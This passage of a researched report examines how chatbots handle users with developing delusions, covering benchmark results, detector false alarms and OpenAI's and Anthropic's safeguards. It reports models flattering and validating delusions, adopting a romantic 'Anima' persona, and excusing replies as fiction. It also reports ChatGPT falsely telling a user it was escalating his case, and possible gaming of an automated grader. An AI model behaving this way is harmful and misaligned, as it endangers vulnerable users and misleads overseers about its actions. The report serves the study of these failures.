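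Models' rankings also depend on the test. In September 2025, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues ran eight models through 16 scripted scenarios in *The Psychogenic Machine*, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models one message a day for 30 days from a simulated user who slowly became psychotic. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of four models that never recognised a clinical problem. Au Yeung and colleagues had found that models did worse when users hinted at their delusions than when they stated them outright, and delusions that develop gradually over a month may be even harder for models to handle.

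### Recognition and false alarms

A chatbot that looks for psychotic content will also come across novelists, religious believers and philosophy students. Lee's delusion was that reality is a simulation, an idea that philosophy seminars routinely discuss. The same reply can be right for one person and wrong for another. With no history, GPT-5.2 treated Lee's claim to have administrator access to reality as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto, which a science fiction writer would have found useful.

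Models can also justify a bad response by treating the conversation as fiction. Grok's reasoning notes sometimes recorded that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it continued without checking. Moore and colleagues saw something similar in a Qwen model, which reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a model could ask what the user intends before assuming that a conversation is fiction, although they consider this an incomplete solution. Asking would at least be a minor interruption, since a novelist could answer in a few seconds.

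Sterna and colleagues describe the opposite error as "premature medicalization". On day 3, when the user had reported only mild odd experiences, Claude Haiku 4.5 interpreted the conversation clinically and told him to step away from the chatbot. He became psychotic later in the script, so in his case the warning was arguably just early. The experiment cannot show how many healthy people would receive the same warning. The other tests cannot show this either, because none included a comparison group of people writing fiction or discussing their faith.

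Trained people find this judgement difficult too. The paired raters of the Human Line reports agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Automated detectors vary even more. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compares four detectors of risky chatbot behaviour on the same 6,237 replies from the *DelusionEval* data. The share of replies they flagged ranged from 14.9% to 37.8%.

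The problem is worse because these cases are rare. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught all of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 700 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so about one alert in 15 would be right. That error rate is tolerable if an alert leads to a gentle question, but not if it locks the user's account or sends police to their home.

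Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* for judging a chatbot's safety by where a whole conversation is heading, which could help address epistemic drift. A novelist's plot and a developing delusion may contain the same sentences, but the novelist is less likely to stop sleeping or start avoiding her family because of them. A detector would need to follow such changes over days or weeks, so the chatbot would have to remember more about its users.

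### Bringing in outside help

Within a conversation, a chatbot can only try to persuade the user, which Nicholls and colleagues consider insufficient when someone's life is in danger. They call for industry-wide escalation pathways, with strict privacy thresholds, that let models flag severe and immediate danger for human review and possibly an emergency referral.

Current models often fail at the simpler step of pointing people to the right help. *DistressBench* (October 2026) tests 25 models on 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model was scored as fully recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one necessary action, such as naming a particular crisis service. For the best model, the figure was 15.9%. Sterna and colleagues found the same gap with delusions. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view of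 the user by day 21 but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot.

Ben-Zion's proposed ban on discussing suicide could make this worse if companies have chatbots simply refuse to talk about it, because a refusal may end the only conversation in which the person would have accepted a referral. Nicholls and colleagues also warn that users who feel dismissed may move to a more permissive chatbot.

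Human review is feasible on a small scale. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one automated safety alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. But the pilot excluded people at higher risk. A public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would also produce far more alerts, and no clinician would know the people who triggered them.

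### Memory, warmth and persona

Companies could also act earlier by changing the features that make a chatbot convincing. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues compare settings such as memory and interpersonal stance to psychiatric drugs. They suggest that both may change how much weight a person gives to social evidence. On this view, a clinic might one day configure a chatbot to suit a particular patient.

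The experiments support some of these proposals. The effects of long histories make memory an obvious setting to limit, although *DelusionEval* did not test the memory features of actual products. Warmth is less straightforward. GPT-4o had the lowest average warmth of the five models in the Nicholls experiment and was still dangerous, while Claude was warmest with the full history and among the safest. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that warmth increases trust, which can help or harm users. Persona may be a better target. When Lee declared his love, Grok told him plainly that it had no emotions. When the researchers changed the prompt to call it Anima and mention shared discoveries, it declared its love in return.

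Whoever controls these settings can also influence what users believe. Morrin and colleagues warn that the same settings could serve extremist groups, products designed to induce spiritual experiences, or political campaigns that use clones of real people. They therefore want governance to address how few people hold this control.

### Involving people with lived experience

The preprint calls for service users and clinicians to help design and test the group's tools. The affiliations on the conference abstract include the Lived Experience Advisory Board at King's, which suggests that people with personal experience of mental illness had some part in the work, though the abstract does not describe their contribution. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a similar process, in which psychologists and people with experience of eating disorders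 worked on a chatbot's tone, safety procedures and content in four phases.

Research with people who have been through a delusional episode with a chatbot is only beginning. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of them for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Many had started with practical tasks, as the group's review would predict, and some came to see the chatbot as an intellectual authority. The participants came from an online community for people with such experiences, so they had at least partly recognised what had happened to them. People who still hold their delusional beliefs would probably describe the chatbot very differently.

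Users' comments raise practical problems for the proposed safeguards. Some had rejected the concerns of people around them, including family, so a message that merely tells the user to talk to a relative may achieve little. One had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, which resembled a reflective check-in but relied on the system that had helped cause the problem. Another told the researchers, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." That person would need a safeguard that still lets them get their work done.

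## What AI companies did afterwards

OpenAI took its first corrective step before Pollak's group published its preprint in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a flattering update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw a problem with the model's behavior, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the automated test results were good, users in a small trial liked the model, and no pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy, so OpenAI released it. The company has since promised to block launches over such problems. It also reported that saved memories can sometimes make sycophancy worse.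 Pollak's group later raised a similar suspicion about memory.

### Break reminders and parental controls

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that OpenAI answered press questions about delusional users with the same prepared statement for more than a month that summer. On 4 August, OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also introduced a pop-up with two buttons, one of them labelled "Keep chatting", that appears in long sessions and asks whether this is a good time for a break.

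Landymore compared the pop-up to the "gamble responsibly" footnote in betting adverts. The comparison is a little harsh, since many of the reported cases involved very long sessions and lost sleep, and an interruption might help some people. But the pop-up responds only to session length, so someone debugging a spreadsheet would see the same pop-up as someone who believes they are decoding messages from God.

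The second post, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), appeared on 26 August. It describes a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the remark as play, and could then reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would make ChatGPT tell such a user to rest. It also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations, the setting in which epistemic drift occurs. At the time, staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others and could refer imminent threats to the police, but they did not refer self-harm cases, for privacy reasons.

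OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and alerts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. These settings might have limited the chatbot use of someone like the 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone, but delusions without signs of self-harm would not trigger an alert.

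### What the 0.07% estimate means

On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first company figures on how many users might be affected. OpenAI had written detailed guides to how psychosis, mania and other conditions show up in conversation, and it used them to look for such signs in ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

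The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the 0.07% to about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. Another category, heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, covers 0.15% of weekly users. This category is closer to the romantic cases in the group's review, and some people fall into both categories.

OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% could be far too high or far too low. OpenAI acknowledges that its detector can raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users, the estimate would be 0.07% even if no user were ill. The detector would also miss anyone who keeps their strange ideas out of the chat or expresses them in ordinary language. The post gives no error rates for the detector, and OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

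The estimate also does not establish cause. It counts people who show signs while using ChatGPT, so a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and asks about his voices counts the same as someone whose delusion grew out of the conversation. Some users would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist. OpenAI did not compare users with non-users, or with their own condition before they started using ChatGPT. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because the same people may appear week after week. A better test would follow users over time. OpenAI could, for example, apply its detector to conversations from before, during and after the April update, although a few days of exposure might be too short to show much.

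### How much the October update helped

The same post reported results for a new version of GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, analysing replies or rating them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that language models graded the automated test.

| Who judged the replies | Compared with | Result for the October model |
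|---|---|---|
| Language models, on over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 92% acceptable, up from 27% |
| Psychiatrists and psychologists, on difficult mental health conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| OpenAI, from live traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer undesired replies |

The first two results are hard to reconcile. On the automated test, the share of unacceptable replies fell by about 90%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a drop of only 39%, even though their baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the August model. The clinicians may have seen different conversations, or OpenAI may have used the same written guides to train and grade the model, which would have taught it to satisfy the automated test in particular. The clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to what a psychiatrist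 would notice, but they belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and they agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI published one sample reply to a user with the delusion that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply includes a plain statement that no aircraft can do this, a calming exercise, and a suggestion to contact a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. Pollak's group asks for much of this. But the reply ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what frightens him most. Continuing the conversation may be right for a user in a panic but not for one who has talked to little else for three weeks.

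Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. Early data from live use showed a slight improvement on mental health, but with low statistical confidence. In December, GPT-5.2 scored higher again on OpenAI's internal tests, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Outside evidence supports that claim. GPT-5.2 had the lowest risk score in the experiment with Lee, and Google's and xAI's models did far worse.

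### Anthropic's measure of encouraging delusions

Anthropic published its own account of user wellbeing in December 2025. To measure "encouragement of user delusion", it had one Claude model play a troubled user over dozens of exchanges and a second model grade the replies, and people checked some of the grades. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1. These figures are relative, so they do not show how often any of the models encouraged a delusion.

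Newer Claude models did much worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them continue real conversations where older models might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In a similar test on conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. Anthropic attributes the low scores on the sycophancy test to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus.

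Opus 4.5 also stopped playing Anima and admitted its part in Lee's delusion. The two findings are compatible because Lee's transcript was full of obvious warning signs, whereas Anthropic used a broad set of conversations that it had not selected for bad replies, and some may have needed little correction. Still, a model that corrects itself well when a user is flagrantly delusional may do poorly when the delusion is only beginning.

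Anthropic has since examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could impair a user's ability to form accurate beliefs, among other harms, The Decoder reported. This is close to what Pollak's group calls epistemic security. In a later study of people seeking personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That rate, the highest for any topic, is concerning because spiritual awakening was one of the three main themes in the group's review, although agreeing too readily about spirituality is far from feeding a psychosis. Anthropic reports that its next model, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other areas.

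### The end of GPT-4o and the start of trusted contacts

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had first removed the model in August 2025 but restored it after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI (2026) attributed the 2026 retirement to low demand, with 0.1% of users choosing the model each day, and did not mention delusions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers still had access to the model, so other companies' products could still run on it. Meanwhile, ChatGPT users had gained controls for the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Morrin and colleagues compare these settings, among others, to psychiatric drugs, but users can adjust them without a clinician.

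The closest match to the group's escalation safeguard came on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who must accept the role. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then aim to review the conversation within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but none of the conversation. The feature does not cover psychosis or mania.

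A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that ran across several conversations. For delusions, Morrin and Au Yeung likewise recommend judging a user by the course of many conversations. OpenAI applies the method only to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports further gains on conversations in which danger emerges gradually, again in tests concerning self-harm and violence.

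Human review also depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Detecting such material may be easier than reviewing it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe in May 2025 that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation internally. The accessible reporting tool with prompt follow-up that Morrin suggested would have met this need.

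### Proposals and products compared

The group's proposals compare as follows with the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between April 2025 and September 2026.

| Proposal | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | None found | Partial: Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about its limits as an AI, with no regular reminder |
| Detection of psychotic content | Full match: training and tests cover delusions, psychosis and mania | Partial: tests cover delusions, but the live detector covers suicide and self-harm |
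| Reflective check-ins | Partial: break reminders based on session length | None found |
| Escalation to outside help | Partial: human review and alerts for self-harm, review of threats to others | Partial: a banner offers helplines for suicide and self-harm |
| Advance instructions written by the patient | Partial: users can name a contact in advance, for self-harm only | None found |
| Involvement of clinicians | Full match: they wrote and rated replies | Partial: in-house experts, and outside clinicians on suicide |
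| Involvement of people with lived experience | None found | Partial: on suicide and self-harm only |

A full match means only that the company does the kind of thing the group proposed, whether or not it works well. The companies have done the most on safeguards they can add by training a model. They have done much less on safeguards that need a patient to prepare something in advance or a person to act on an alert about psychosis.

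### Could existing settings hold a safety plan?

In principle, a patient could paste a personalised instruction protocol into ChatGPT's custom instructions today. Owen, the invented patient with the tide tables, could list his themes and warning signs there. He could also name his sister Carys as his trusted contact, but he could not add his nurse because the feature allows only one contact. ChatGPT would not alert Carys about sleeplessness or hidden codes.

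The chatbot might not follow the plan when it mattered. OpenAI has admitted that its models' safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, and a patient's paragraph of instructions may well be less robust than that training. The model can also change after a patient tests the plan. OpenAI published GPT-5.1's system card on 12 November 2025 and withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. A patient who tested a plan on it with a nurse in December would have been using a different model by spring, so someone would have to repeat the test after each change.

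Memory is a worse place for a plan than the instructions, because the chatbot may select and reword what it saves and could save the delusion alongside the plan. OpenAI's safety summaries carry a narrow set of warnings from one conversation to the next without turning them into general memory. But a model writes these notes, OpenAI keeps them for only a limited time, and they don't cover psychosis. Neither company has announced a version that the patient writes and a clinic can check, though it would be a modest extension of the same technique.

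### Resemblance, influence and legal pressure

Neither company mentioned Pollak, Morrin or their paper in its announcements. OpenAI's admission of 4 August came only a few weeks after the preprint, so the paper could have influenced it. But by then the company had already worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate its models' replies, and had hired a full-time psychiatrist. OpenAI does not list all the members of its clinical network, so it could also have had private contact with the group, though there is no public evidence of this.

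The similarities have simpler explanations. Others had raised the problem earlier, including Østergaard, who warned in 2023 that chatbots could trigger delusions in vulnerable people, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in fragile users and had been tracking users' attachment to its models for about a year. A clinician asked to improve a chatbot's replies to a psychotic user would also probably suggest much of what the group did, even without having read the preprint.

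The role of legal pressure is better documented. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. Both The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) report that the parental controls came after that lawsuit. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. OpenAI says the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped inform its approach to parental controls, an acknowledgement that none of the group's proposals has received.

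More lawsuits followed, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) disclosed that a court had combined several mental health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The post also announced the upcoming trusted-contact feature. Lawsuits over suicide may help explain why alerts to parents and trusted contacts cover self-harm but not psychosis, although self-harm is also easier to define and has established helplines.

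Pollak and Morrin came closest to judging these steps in their 2026 experiment with Nicholls, in which they credited the safer models with real improvement. They also called for escalation pathways there, several months after OpenAI began sending alerts to parents.
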